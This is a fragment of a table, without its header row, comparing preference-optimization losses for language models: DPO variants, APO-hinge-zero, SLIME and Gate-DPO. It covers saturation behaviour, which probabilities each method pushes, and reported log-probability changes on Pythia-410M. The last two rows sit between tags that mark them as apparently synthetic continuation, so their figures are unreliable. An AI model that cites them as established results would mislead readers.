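| DPO with anchor | Never | $y^+$ | Yes | — |
| DPO with Im and colleagues' penalty | Never | Combined probability of the pair | Yes | Roughly unchanged |
| APO-hinge-zero | At a separate target for each response | Each response, but only after the other saturates | Yes | — |
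| SLIME | At $m = 1.5$ | $y^+$ and the tokens of $y^-$ | No | — |
| Gate-DPO | Never, but weakens against an improbable $y^-$ | Nothing directly | Yes | +1.2 to +1.3 nats on Pythia-410M dialogue, against −11.9 for DPO |
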